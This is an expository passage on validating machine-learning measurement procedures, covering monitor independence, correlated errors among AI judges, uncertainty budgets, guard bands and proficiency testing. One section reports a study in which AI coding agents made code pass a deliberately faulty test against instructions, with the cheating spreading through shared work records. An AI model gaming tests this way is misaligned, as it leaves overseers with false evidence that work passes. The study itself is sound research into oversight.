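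The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets a team split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A level D requirement can become one at C and one at A, or two at B. It can also stay at D for one part while the other needs only ordinary quality management. A team could therefore develop a simple monitor to level D and make far lower demands on the neural network it checks.

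This is close to the argument that surrounding checks can replace evaluation of the model, but the standard makes it conditional on an analysis of common causes and of failures that spread from one part to the other. If the parts are not independent enough, both must meet the original level. Running the same software twice does not make them independent enough. The standard sets no limit on the rate of joint failures, so whether parts are "sufficiently independent" remains a matter of judgement.

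Even a good monitor can become less effective when nobody has changed it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate safety monitor, and found that training the network further could reduce the share of its errors that the monitor caught. Some training made the network safer on its own but made the car as a whole less safe.

Retraining can reduce a network's dangerous errors but increase the number that its monitor misses. Suppose the network makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 situations, and the monitor catches 95 and misses five. Retraining removes 40 errors that the monitor would have caught and introduces four that it misses. The network now makes 64 errors instead of 100, but the monitor misses nine instead of five. Because the detection rate depends on both the network and the monitor, an assessor can't assume that the rate measured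 with the old network applies to the new one.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Operators often use a second language model, called an *AI judge*, to check the first, because it is cheap and can assess almost anything. The judge is far from perfect, so its value depends on how often it is wrong about the same things as the model it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This happened more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would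 have made the same mistake.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since the wrong answers are meant to look attractive. Mistakes in the answer key could add to it, because two good models would then both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% to the Qwen model's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more like each other's. Goel and colleagues note that these findings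 are correlations and that they did not establish the cause.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

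9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges would never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But the panel was also worth about two votes in a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

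Other tests fit this pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

### Whether different companies' models help

An operator might therefore choose a judge from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. They use a version of the earlier formula in which r is the correlation between the errors:

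P(both accept a false statement) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models accept 10% of false statements and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, they accept the same false statement in 3.7% of cases. Reducing r to 0.2 lowers this to 2.8%, while halving both error rates and keeping r at 0.3 lowers it to about 1.7%. In the experiment, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the rate rose slightly. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by knowing which companies made the models.

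Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, an operator asks both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. If both consistently answer that 61 is larger, the test misses the error, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

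Programs written by AI can fail together, but voting among them can still reduce failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them. A vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

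Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that across 224 programming problems, voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% if one model had written all of them. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

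### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also start to fail together because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

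Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record did not show whether work had passed, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An assessor who tested these agents only one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat.

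In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a detection rate of 99.4%. The reviewer was the same model as the agents it checked, so sharing a base model doesn't always mean sharing a blind spot. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. If the reviewer kept catching cheats at the same rate, an increase in cheating from 7% to 34% would raise the residual error rate from about 0.04% to 0.2%. An operator therefore can't calculate the residual rate here by multiplying a fixed error rate by the share of errors missed, because the rejected cheats left in the record change the error rate.

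Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, and 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show that cheating can spread but not how often it does in ordinary use.

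### Where to look for shared sources

Standards for independent verification usually ask whether the checkers have their own methods, managers and budget. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all these requirements and still use the same AI model. An assessor therefore has to trace what the model and its check have in common:

- Data: if neither network saw foam during training, both may misread it. Language models from different companies often learn from much the same public text.
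- Base model: two products with different names may be adapted versions of one model. The operator should ask both suppliers, and also measure how often the products make the same mistakes.
- Prompt: a judge that receives the same instructions, retrieved documents or record of earlier work as the model can take over an error from them.
- Sensor: two networks that use one camera both depend on its lens and lamp. A balance avoids this, unless it gets the vial's empty weight from the camera's reading of a label.
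- Specification: if someone enters the lower limit as 9.50 mL instead of 9.80 mL, the network and the balance will both pass a vial that holds 9.6 mL, and their agreement will look like confirmation.
- Staff: an engineer who forgot amber glass when choosing the training images will probably forget it again when choosing the vials for testing the check. Someone who has not worked on the model should choose them.

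## Calibrating the whole procedure and stating its uncertainty

Even if the network and the balance share no source of error, a vial that the network reads as 10.17 mL may have a true volume outside the limits, although the reading is within them. To decide what to do with the vial, the plant needs to know how far its readings tend to be from the true volume. The fifth condition therefore requires a result tied to reference values, with a stated uncertainty, over the range in use.

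Laboratories work out measurement uncertainty with the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), whose core text is JCGM (2008). BIPM's *JCGM Publications*, the official list of such guides, still includes that text.

### How uncertain inputs make a result uncertain

The first step is to write down the measurement model, here the formula that the plant's laboratory uses for a vial's reference volume (ρ is the density of the liquid):

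V = (m_full − m_empty) / ρ

Each input has a *standard uncertainty*, which is a standard deviation. The laboratory can calculate it from repeated readings or base it on other information, such as a calibration certificate. Suppose it is 0.005 g for each weighing and 0.0007 g/mL for the density of 1.00 g/mL.

The laboratory then works out how strongly each input affects the result. A *sensitivity coefficient* is the change in the result per unit of change in one input, or in mathematical terms a partial derivative. If the full weight is 0.001 g too high, the volume comes out 0.001 mL too high, so the coefficient is 1. An error of 0.001 g/mL in the density changes the volume by 0.010 mL in the opposite direction, so that coefficient is −10. If the errors are independent, the laboratory multiplies each uncertainty by its coefficient, adds the squares and takes the root:

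√(0.005² + 0.005² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.010 mL

The general formula has a second term for errors that are not independent:

u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

Here u is the uncertainty of the result, the uᵢ are the uncertainties of the inputs, and the cᵢ are the sensitivity coefficients. The second sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and r is the correlation between the errors of the two inputs in each pair.

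Correlated errors can make a result more or less certain. If the balance reads 0.005 g too high both times, the error disappears when the laboratory subtracts one weight from the other, and only the 0.007 mL from the density remains. When quantities are added, correlated errors add up too. In JCGM's example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000 Ω resistors against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. Connected in series, the resistors have a combined uncertainty of 1 Ω. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 Ω.

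The formula also approximates the measurement model as a straight line over the range of likely errors, which is inaccurate when the model curves strongly. For example, the camera may point slightly up or down, with a standard uncertainty of 5°. At an angle θ, heights in the picture are multiplied by cos θ. The cosine curve is flat at zero, so the sensitivity coefficient is 0 and the formula gives no uncertainty from tilt, even though tilt in either direction makes the liquid look lower.

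*Monte Carlo propagation* avoids this problem. A computer draws random values for all inputs from their probability distributions, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty. For the tilted camera, the readings of a 10 mL vial would be about 0.04 mL too low on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 mL. The supplement to the GUM on this method, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), recommends a million draws for a 95% interval, according to *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). The method also works for neural networks, since the computer only has to run them. But it may be less familiar to the people who need it. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024) looked at 24 European courses for laboratory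 staff and found that 23 taught the formula and 8 taught Monte Carlo propagation.

### When the measurement model is a neural network

Both methods calculate how input errors affect the result, assuming that the measurement model is right. This is reasonable for weighing, because volume is known to equal mass divided by density. *Modelling of Measuring Systems* (Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model adds no uncertainty of its own if the physics is clearly known, but that a model derived from data needs its *functional uncertainty* evaluated. A network, for example, could output the wrong volume even from a perfect picture.

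The GUM allows a measurement model to exist only as an algorithm, and requires the user to add input quantities if data show that the model is not accurate enough. The plant can therefore treat the network's error as one more input, with a sensitivity coefficient of 1. The plant has to estimate the size of that error from reference data because it can't calculate it from physics.

Suppose the plant photographs 200 vials on the line and then weighs them in the laboratory. If the network reads 0.02 mL too high on average, the plant subtracts 0.02 mL from every future reading. The remaining differences have a standard deviation of 0.034 mL. Part of this is *repeatability*, the variation between readings of the same vial, which the plant measures by photographing one vial many times. A little comes from the weighings. After removing both, the plant is left with about 0.030 mL for the network's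 own error, and it can draw up an uncertainty budget:

| Component | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Reference value | 0.010 mL |
| Repeatability | 0.015 mL |
| Model error | 0.030 mL |
| Combined: √(0.010² + 0.015² + 0.030²) | 0.035 mL |

An error in the density would shift all 200 reference volumes, and therefore the correction, by the same amount. The comparison could not reveal such an error, so the reference value stays in the budget. Lanza and colleagues consider this a common weakness, since most machine-learning models are trained as if their data were free of error.

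Laboratories usually report an *expanded uncertainty*, the combined value multiplied by a factor, often 2. For the plant, this gives 0.07 mL. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of readings are within 0.07 mL of the true volume.

In this budget, halving the model error would reduce the combined uncertainty from 0.035 to 0.023 mL, while halving the reference uncertainty would reduce it only to 0.034 mL. Adel and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the model is often larger for machine learning than for physics-based models, so many operators will probably also find that the model contributes more uncertainty than the reference.

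Engineers can investigate the sources of the model error by varying the conditions and watching how the readings change. Lanza and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and colleagues did this for a network that outlines injection-moulded parts in images so that their dimensions can be measured. Zhang's team changed the camera settings to estimate the contribution from the camera and lighting, and retrained the network repeatedly to estimate the contribution from the training data, including differences between the people who labelled them. A plant that bought its network from a supplier could change the camera settings but probably couldn't retrain the network.

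### Guard bands

The plant can now decide whether to release the vial that reads 10.17 mL. The reading is 0.03 mL below the upper limit of 10.20 mL, a little less than one standard uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that the vial is overfilled is about 20%. For a vial that reads exactly 10.20 mL, the chance is 50%.

To reduce the risk, the plant can set its acceptance limits inside the tolerance. The gap between each acceptance limit and the nearest tolerance limit is a *guard band*. JCGM (2012) describes a common rule that makes the guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty. With a guard band of 0.07 mL on each side, the plant accepts only readings from 9.87 to 10.13 mL. A vial that reads 10.13 mL has a 2.3% chance of being outside the tolerance, and a vial that reads closer to the target has a smaller chance.

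The guard band makes the plant discard more good vials. Suppose the filling machine is accurate on average and its volumes have a standard deviation of 0.05 mL. Then fewer than one vial in 10,000 is outside the tolerance. The plant would reject about 10 vials per batch without a guard band, but it rejects about 300 with one, almost all of them good. A more accurate network would allow a narrower guard band, so the plant has a financial reason to improve the network as well as a medical one.

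Inspectors of measuring instruments often don't use a guard band. JCGM describes a legal metrology rule that lets them accept any instrument whose measured error is within the permitted limits, provided the expanded uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error. The same ratio would limit the plant's expanded uncertainty to 0.067 mL, so its 0.07 mL would be slightly too high. Under this rule, the maker and the user share the risk of wrong decisions, which is easier to defend for shop scales than for an anaesthetic.

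### Averaging readings that share an error

Taking several readings and averaging them is another way to reduce uncertainty. If n readings each have a model error of σ, and r is the correlation between their errors, the error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Averaging four independent readings reduces the model error from 0.030 to 0.015 mL. If the readings' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 0.028 mL, and even an unlimited number of readings would not bring it below 0.027 mL. A high correlation is likely if one network reads four pictures of the same vial. If the vial is slightly too wide inside, all four readings will be wrong in the same direction.

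Repeatability, by contrast, comes from random variation between pictures, so taking four pictures halves it to 0.0075 mL. If the plant assumed that the model errors were also independent, it would calculate a combined uncertainty of 0.020 mL and accept readings within 0.16 mL of the target. But if the correlation between those errors is 0.8, the combined uncertainty is 0.030 mL, and a vial at the new acceptance limit has about a 9% chance of being outside the tolerance instead of 2.3%. Like the joint failures of a model and its check, this correlation has to be estimated from data. The plant can do this by taking four readings of each reference vial and calculating the correlation between their errors.

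### The Naples method

*Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models* (Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for using neural networks within the GUM. The procedure applies to networks that output a number and always give the same output for the same input.

The user first trains the network on accurate data that cover the conditions and full range of the intended use, then calibrates it like an instrument. For each of many reference values, the user gives the network different inputs that should all produce that value. The difference between the average output and the reference value is the bias, and the spread of the outputs gives the model's uncertainty. The user then fits a straight line through the results and uses it to correct later readings. If the uncertainty or the bias is too large, the user improves the training data and starts again. Finally, the user compares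 the model's uncertainty with the uncertainty from the inputs. If the model's uncertainty is negligible by comparison, the ordinary GUM methods apply.

The first test was a circuit for measuring resistances from 100 to 5,000 Ω, with a target uncertainty of 1%. The exact formula is known, so the researchers could check the network against it. They trained the network on 5,000 simulated examples at 50 different resistances. In calibration, with 30 new examples for each resistance, the uncertainty came close to 1% at many points. They then trained a new network on 490,000 examples at 4,900 resistances, and it met the target. When they measured a real resistor of about 1,100 Ω, only the second network's result agreed with the formula within the uncertainties.

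For the second test, the researchers estimated the electrical output of a power plant from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and condenser vacuum, a problem without a convenient formula. Calibration showed that the network rarely gave extreme values. Most of its estimates were between 440 and 470 MW, while the true values ranged from about 430 to 475 MW, and the bias was largest at both ends. Training on data with less noise reduced the problem. The final model uncertainty was 0.14%, compared with 0.77% from the inputs, so the researchers considered the model's contribution negligible.

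A similar bias would be dangerous on the filling line, because underfilled vials are at the edge of the range. Suppose the network reports only half of each vial's deviation from 10 mL. It reads a vial that holds 9.75 mL as 9.875 mL, and the vial passes even with the guard band. In ordinary production, where volumes have a standard deviation of 0.05 mL, this fault causes errors of only about 0.025 mL, which is within the plant's estimate of the model error. To find the fault, the plant has to deliberately underfill some reference vials and overfill others.

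The Naples method has two limitations that matter here. Its uncertainty describes the average of 30 outputs, but a user normally relies on a single one. If the 30 errors are independent, a single output is about 5.5 times as uncertain as their average. For the power plant that would be almost 0.8%, about as large as the uncertainty from the inputs and certainly not negligible. (Some of this spread comes from noise that the researchers added to the inputs, so the network's own share is smaller.)

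The other limitation is that Angrisani and colleagues leave to future work the case where the model's uncertainty is not negligible. On the filling line, the model's uncertainty is the largest component. The vial budget adds its square to the squares of the other components, which the GUM allows if the errors are independent. That assumption needs checking because droplets on the glass, for example, could affect both the repeatability and the model error.

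### When the output is a category

Some networks output a category, such as "acceptable" or "underfilled", instead of a volume. A category has no standard deviation, so the plant can't calculate a guard band for it. In the current metrological vocabulary, assigning a category does not count as measurement.

*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a classification network should output a probability for every category. It lists five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data, inputs with too little information to determine the category, the choice of model, the values of its parameters, and errors in the new input.

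They also explain how to carry the probabilities into a later calculation. Suppose a network identifies which of two moulds a vial came from, and a formula then converts the liquid's height into a volume. The height corresponds to 10.00 mL in a standard vial and 10.20 mL in a wide one, and the network gives the standard mould a probability of 90%. The expected volume is 0.9 × 10.00 + 0.1 × 10.20 = 10.02 mL. Doubt about the mould alone adds a standard uncertainty of 0.06 mL, more than everything in the earlier budget combined. A program that passed on only the most likely mould would omit this uncertainty.

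Bilson and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies forest, cropland, grassland and settlements in satellite images of an area in Scotland. They trained it on 10% of about 189,000 pixels in an image from June 2020. It misclassified 1.2% of the other pixels in that image and 5.7% of the pixels in an image taken exactly a year later. They also scored the classifier's predicted probabilities on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing how common each category is. The score rose from 0.08 on the first image to 0.57 on the second, so the probabilities also became much less trustworthy.

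Both error rates may be too low. The researchers took the "true" categories from existing maps and kept only pixels that had not changed for three years and that another machine-learning model had classified with more than 95% confidence. This probably removed many difficult cases, and it means the reference values were not independent of machine learning.

The second test used light sensors of the kind found in smartwatches to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The network was trained on data from 110 patients and was wrong for 20.9% of the recordings from 24 others. Its probabilities scored 0.87, only slightly better than a guess based on how common the condition was in the data. The method did not account for the choice of model or explicitly model errors in the new inputs. A proper framework for expressing uncertainty therefore doesn't guarantee good probabilities, but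 comparing them with reference data can show how good they are.

### Uncertainty estimates and rare errors

Other methods estimate the uncertainty of each output separately. Lanza and colleagues review many of them. In an *ensemble*, engineers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, they run a single network many times, with randomly chosen parts switched off each time, and look at how much the output varies. Both methods can understate the uncertainty when the networks or runs share a mistake. If none of the training pictures contained foam, five networks might all misread a foamy vial as 10.0 mL.

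*Conformal prediction* uses reference data instead. Suppose the plant sorts the network's errors on 199 reference vials from smallest to largest, and the 190th is 0.06 mL. The true volume of the next vial then has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.06 mL of the reading. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed, as long as the next vial comes from the same population as the reference vials. But the 95% is an average over all vials, so the interval could be wrong for every foamy vial if it is right for enough of the others.

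The vial budget has the same problem. JCGM states that an uncertainty evaluation can't account for a systematic effect that nobody has recognised, and does not cover blunders. In a batch of 10,000 vials, 50 foamy ones hold 9.5 mL but read 10.0 mL, an error more than 14 times the combined standard uncertainty. If 200 reference vials are chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none has this error, in which case the budget will not include it.

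Including the foamy vials would only partly help. If the plant measured enough vials to include them in the right proportion, the model error would rise from 0.030 to about 0.046 mL and the expanded uncertainty to about 0.10 mL. The plant would then accept readings from 9.90 to 10.10 mL. A foamy vial with a reading of 10.0 mL would still pass, because no guard band can catch an error that puts the reading in the middle of the range. The 2.3% risk at the acceptance limit would also no longer be valid, since it depends on normally distributed errors.

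Calibration is therefore good evidence about a procedure's ordinary errors but weak evidence about rare, large ones. The plant still needs a separate check for those, such as weighing.

### Air sensors and the limits of correction

Learned corrections for low-cost air sensors, for example, work well within the conditions researchers sampled and fail outside them. Many of these sensors estimate the amount of fine particles in the air from the light the particles scatter. Humidity makes some particles swell, so the sensors read too high on damp days. To correct this, researchers put sensors next to the accurate monitors that regulators use and fit a formula to the differences.

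*Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data collected with the PurpleAir sensor* (Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements, 2021) calibrates a popular brand of air sensor using almost 12,000 daily averages from 16 states. The uncorrected sensors read about 40% too high in most of the country. A simple formula with a term for humidity reduced the typical error from 8 to 3 micrograms per cubic metre, at an average concentration of 9. More complicated formulas did not do substantially better on independent data.

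Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2023) then tested the correction on 50 pollution events in *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data in smoke, dust, and wintertime urban pollution events*. It worked well for smoke and ordinary city pollution, but during dust storms the corrected values were too low by a factor of five to six. The sensors detect dust particles poorly, and a correction fitted mainly to other kinds of particles could not make up for that. An uncertainty calculated from the original comparison would have been far too small on those days.

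A more flexible correction could also use inputs such as the time of day, the weather or readings from nearby monitors. This might reduce the average error, but it raises the question of when adjusted data stop being a measurement, which Hagler, Williams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Air Quality Sensors and Data Adjustment Algorithms*. A correction that has learned that pollution peaks at 8 a.m. on weekdays could output a convincing peak every weekday morning even if the sensor were broken. The result would be nearly right on most days, but it would miss a fire next door, when people need the sensor most.

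Sensitivity coefficients are one way to check whether the output measures the air around the sensor. If that air changes while the time, the weather and the other monitors' readings stay the same, the output should change by the right amount. If the output hardly changes, it is a prediction from other information, even if it is accurate on average.

The vial network could have the same fault. A program that ignored the picture and always output 10.00 mL would have an error of 0.05 mL in ordinary production, because that is how much the volumes vary. The plant might calculate an expanded uncertainty of about 0.10 mL, set its guard bands accordingly, and release every vial, including any empty ones. Testing the program on reference vials with deliberately wrong volumes would reveal the fault.

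### Is this model evaluation under another name?

The plant has now evaluated the model, but only for one use, by testing the network on hundreds of vials, correcting its bias and estimating its error. The plant did not need to know what the training data were, how the network works or what it would do with pictures of anything else. It could have calibrated the procedure in the same way if a technician with a ruler had produced the readings.

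This saves the plant a lot of work, but the result does not transfer to other uses. On the second line, the expanded uncertainty of 0.07 mL is larger than the 0.05 mL tolerance, so no acceptable readings would remain after subtracting the guard bands. A different type of glass or a new camera would also need new reference data, and deciding when to recalibrate is a separate problem.

Lanza and colleagues describe a German industry guideline, VDA 5.3, that takes a similar approach to inspection by machine learning. High-risk tasks need rigorous validation, while low-risk tasks may rely on error rates or expert review, with monitoring and later revalidation. But even for a single use, somebody has to choose the conditions to sample. Physics suggests what to vary when testing a balance, such as temperature, draughts and whether it is level. Staff at the plant can think of foam, droplets and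 amber glass when testing a network, but they have no theory for determining when the list is complete.

JCGM's account of the GUM supports the sceptic on this point. It describes evaluating uncertainty as "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one", because the evaluation depends on detailed knowledge of the measurement. Some of that knowledge can come from experience on the line, and some from people who know how similar networks have failed. If the plant can't get enough from these sources, it has to either examine the network and its training data to find out which conditions to test, or keep weighing every vial.

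## Testing the procedure against outside reference values

So far the plant has judged its network using its own balance, density figure and choice of test vials. This comparison can't reveal an error in the density figure, but an outsider who determined the volumes independently would notice it. Medical laboratories once had a similar problem. Outside quality programmes began in the mid-twentieth century and revealed large discrepancies between laboratories (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022, *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*).

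The sixth condition requires outside tests under ordinary working conditions. The established method is proficiency testing, which is good at revealing a constant bias but much worse at finding rare failures. Participants also usually know which samples are test samples.

### From the first vial to the report

Organisers of proficiency tests follow two international standards. ISO/IEC 17043 covers how to run a scheme, and ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) covers the statistics. According to *Interlaboratory Comparative Tests in Ready-Mixed Concrete Quality Assessment*, ISO/IEC 17043 describes proficiency testing as evaluation against criteria set in advance, so an organiser can't decide what counts as good after seeing the results.

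Suppose an organiser wants to test plants that measure fill volumes. It first chooses a *scheme standard deviation*, here 0.05 mL, to express how far results may reasonably scatter. According to the standard's introduction, as reproduced by Metrologus (2025), the organiser should preferably base this choice on how the results will be used.

The organiser then prepares 200 sealed vials and checks that they are *homogeneous*, meaning that they hold practically the same volume. Otherwise a plant could score badly because of its vial. The organiser picks at least ten vials at random, measures each twice and calculates how much of the variation comes from differences between vials. The usual limit is 0.3 times the scheme standard deviation, which is 0.015 mL here. The organiser also measures some vials again after storage, in case liquid has evaporated.

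A 2023 test of firearms examiners shows why this step matters. The examiners had to decide whether a particular gun had fired certain bullets. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that one laboratory bought two sets of the test bullets. The same guns had fired both sets, but the marks were clear enough for a definite answer in only one set. When examiners gave different answers, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to their skill and how much to the bullets.

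Next the organiser sets the *assigned value*, which it will judge the results against. It can calculate the value from how it made the samples, take it from a certified reference material, or have one reference laboratory or several expert laboratories measure it. It can also use the consensus of the participants, for example the median of their results. For the vials, the organiser weighs the liquid and gets 10.00 mL with an expanded uncertainty of 0.02 mL.

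The participants then receive their samples. *Proficiency of European GMO control laboratories to quantify MON89788 soybean* describes a test in which food laboratories measured how much genetically modified soybean a meat pâté contained. The samples travelled on dry ice, and the laboratories had six weeks to report. They could use their routine method as it was or optimise it first, which they would be unlikely to do for every supermarket pâté they test.

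The organiser removes obvious blunders from the results, such as a volume in the wrong unit, before calculating any statistics. It then scores the results and sends each participant a report. A participant with a bad score has to find the cause, correct it and work out whether the same fault affected real results. For the plant, that could mean recalling a batch. A later round can show whether the correction worked. *Toward a National Tuberculosis Lateral-Flow Urine Lipoarabinomannan (LF-LAM) External Quality Assessment Program* describes a Thai programme for a tuberculosis urine test in which the second round retested all 30 laboratories from the first, including those that had failed.

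### Two scores for one result

The most common score is the *z score*, the difference between the reported value x and the assigned value X, divided by the scheme standard deviation σ:

z = (x − X) / σ

A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score of 3 or more in either direction requires action, and anything in between is a warning. If the plant's procedure gives 10.09 mL for the 10.00 mL vial, then z = 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8, and the plant passes.

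The *Eₙ number* divides the same difference by the expanded uncertainties of the laboratory and of the assigned value, combined:

Eₙ = (x − X) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

A result is satisfactory if Eₙ is between −1 and 1. The plant states an expanded uncertainty of 0.07 mL, which it calculated from its uncertainty budget, and the organiser's is 0.02 mL. This gives Eₙ = 0.09 / √(0.07² + 0.02²) = 1.24, so the plant fails.

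Both scores are right because they test different things. The z score tests whether the result is good enough for the scheme's purpose, and the Eₙ number tests whether the laboratory's stated uncertainty is believable. A plant with a crude procedure could report 10.20 mL with an uncertainty of 0.30 mL. Its z score would be 4, but its Eₙ would be only 0.67 because its stated uncertainty is so large.

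The original plant's failure on Eₙ is serious despite its good z score. The plant set its guard bands at 0.07 mL and accepts every vial with a reading of at least 9.87 mL. If its readings are always 0.09 mL too high, an accepted vial may hold only 9.78 mL, below the limit of 9.80 mL. The plant could find and remove the cause of the error, or it could raise its stated uncertainty to 0.10 mL. Raising the uncertainty would bring Eₙ down to 0.88, but it would also require wider guard bands, so the plant would throw away more good vials.

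One failing Eₙ value does not prove that the plant's uncertainty claim is wrong. An expanded uncertainty normally covers about 95% of errors, so even a plant with a correct claim fails about one time in twenty. If it measures ten vials and the errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. The plant should measure several more vials before it changes anything. If all the readings are about 0.09 mL too high, its measurements are biased.

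Neither score works for a network that only sorts vials into "acceptable" and "underfilled". The organiser can instead count the vials the network misclassifies. ISO notes that the standard's methods for such results can also apply to expert judgement, as long as there is an independent reference value or a consensus to compare the answers with.

### When the participants share an error

Consensus values are easy to obtain, but they can hide an error that most participants share. Suppose twelve plants take part, and eleven of them use the same vendor's network, which reads 0.12 mL too low in amber glass. If the organiser sends amber vials containing 10.00 mL and uses the median result as the assigned value, that value will be about 9.88 mL. The eleven plants get z scores near 0. The twelfth plant weighs its vials, correctly reports 10.00 mL and gets a z score of 2.4, which counts as a warning.

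If the organiser had weighed the vials itself, all eleven plants would have had a z score of −2.4, and someone would probably have called the vendor. An assessor who sees a good score should therefore ask where the assigned value came from and, if it was a consensus, how many participants used the same model.

The firearms test had a related weakness. None of the questioned bullets came from the gun in question. One was easy to exclude because a different type of gun had fired it. For the other three, about 19% of the answers wrongly reported a match, and almost half were "inconclusive". The organiser, Collaborative Testing Services, knew which gun had fired each bullet, but it scored "inconclusive" as correct because so many participants had chosen it. That answer may be sensible for a damaged bullet, but when the majority decides what is correct, the test can't show whether the majority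 is too cautious or has missed something it should have seen.

### What ten items a year can show

Suppose the plant measures ten test vials a year, and its network fails badly on 1% of all vials. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so the plant would get a perfect report in about nine years out of ten. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, it would need to measure 299 vials, which would take 30 years.

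Real schemes are not much larger. The Thai programme sent three specimens in each of four rounds. The South East England General Histopathology EQA Scheme, which tests doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, sends ten scored cases three times a year. Those thirty cases a year have a 26% chance of revealing a failure that affects 1% of cases.

An organiser can make the test more likely to reveal a fault by choosing difficult items. Suppose, as before, that 1% of vials contain foam and that the network misreads a tenth of those. Ten ordinary vials then have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but if five of the ten contain foam, the chance is 41%. However, the organiser has to know that foam is a problem, and the result can no longer be used to estimate how often the network fails in ordinary use.

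Commercial pressure can push organisers to make proficiency tests easier. Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services has acknowledged such pressure, and that error rates in the company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less. Examiners' good results are still presented in court as evidence of their reliability.

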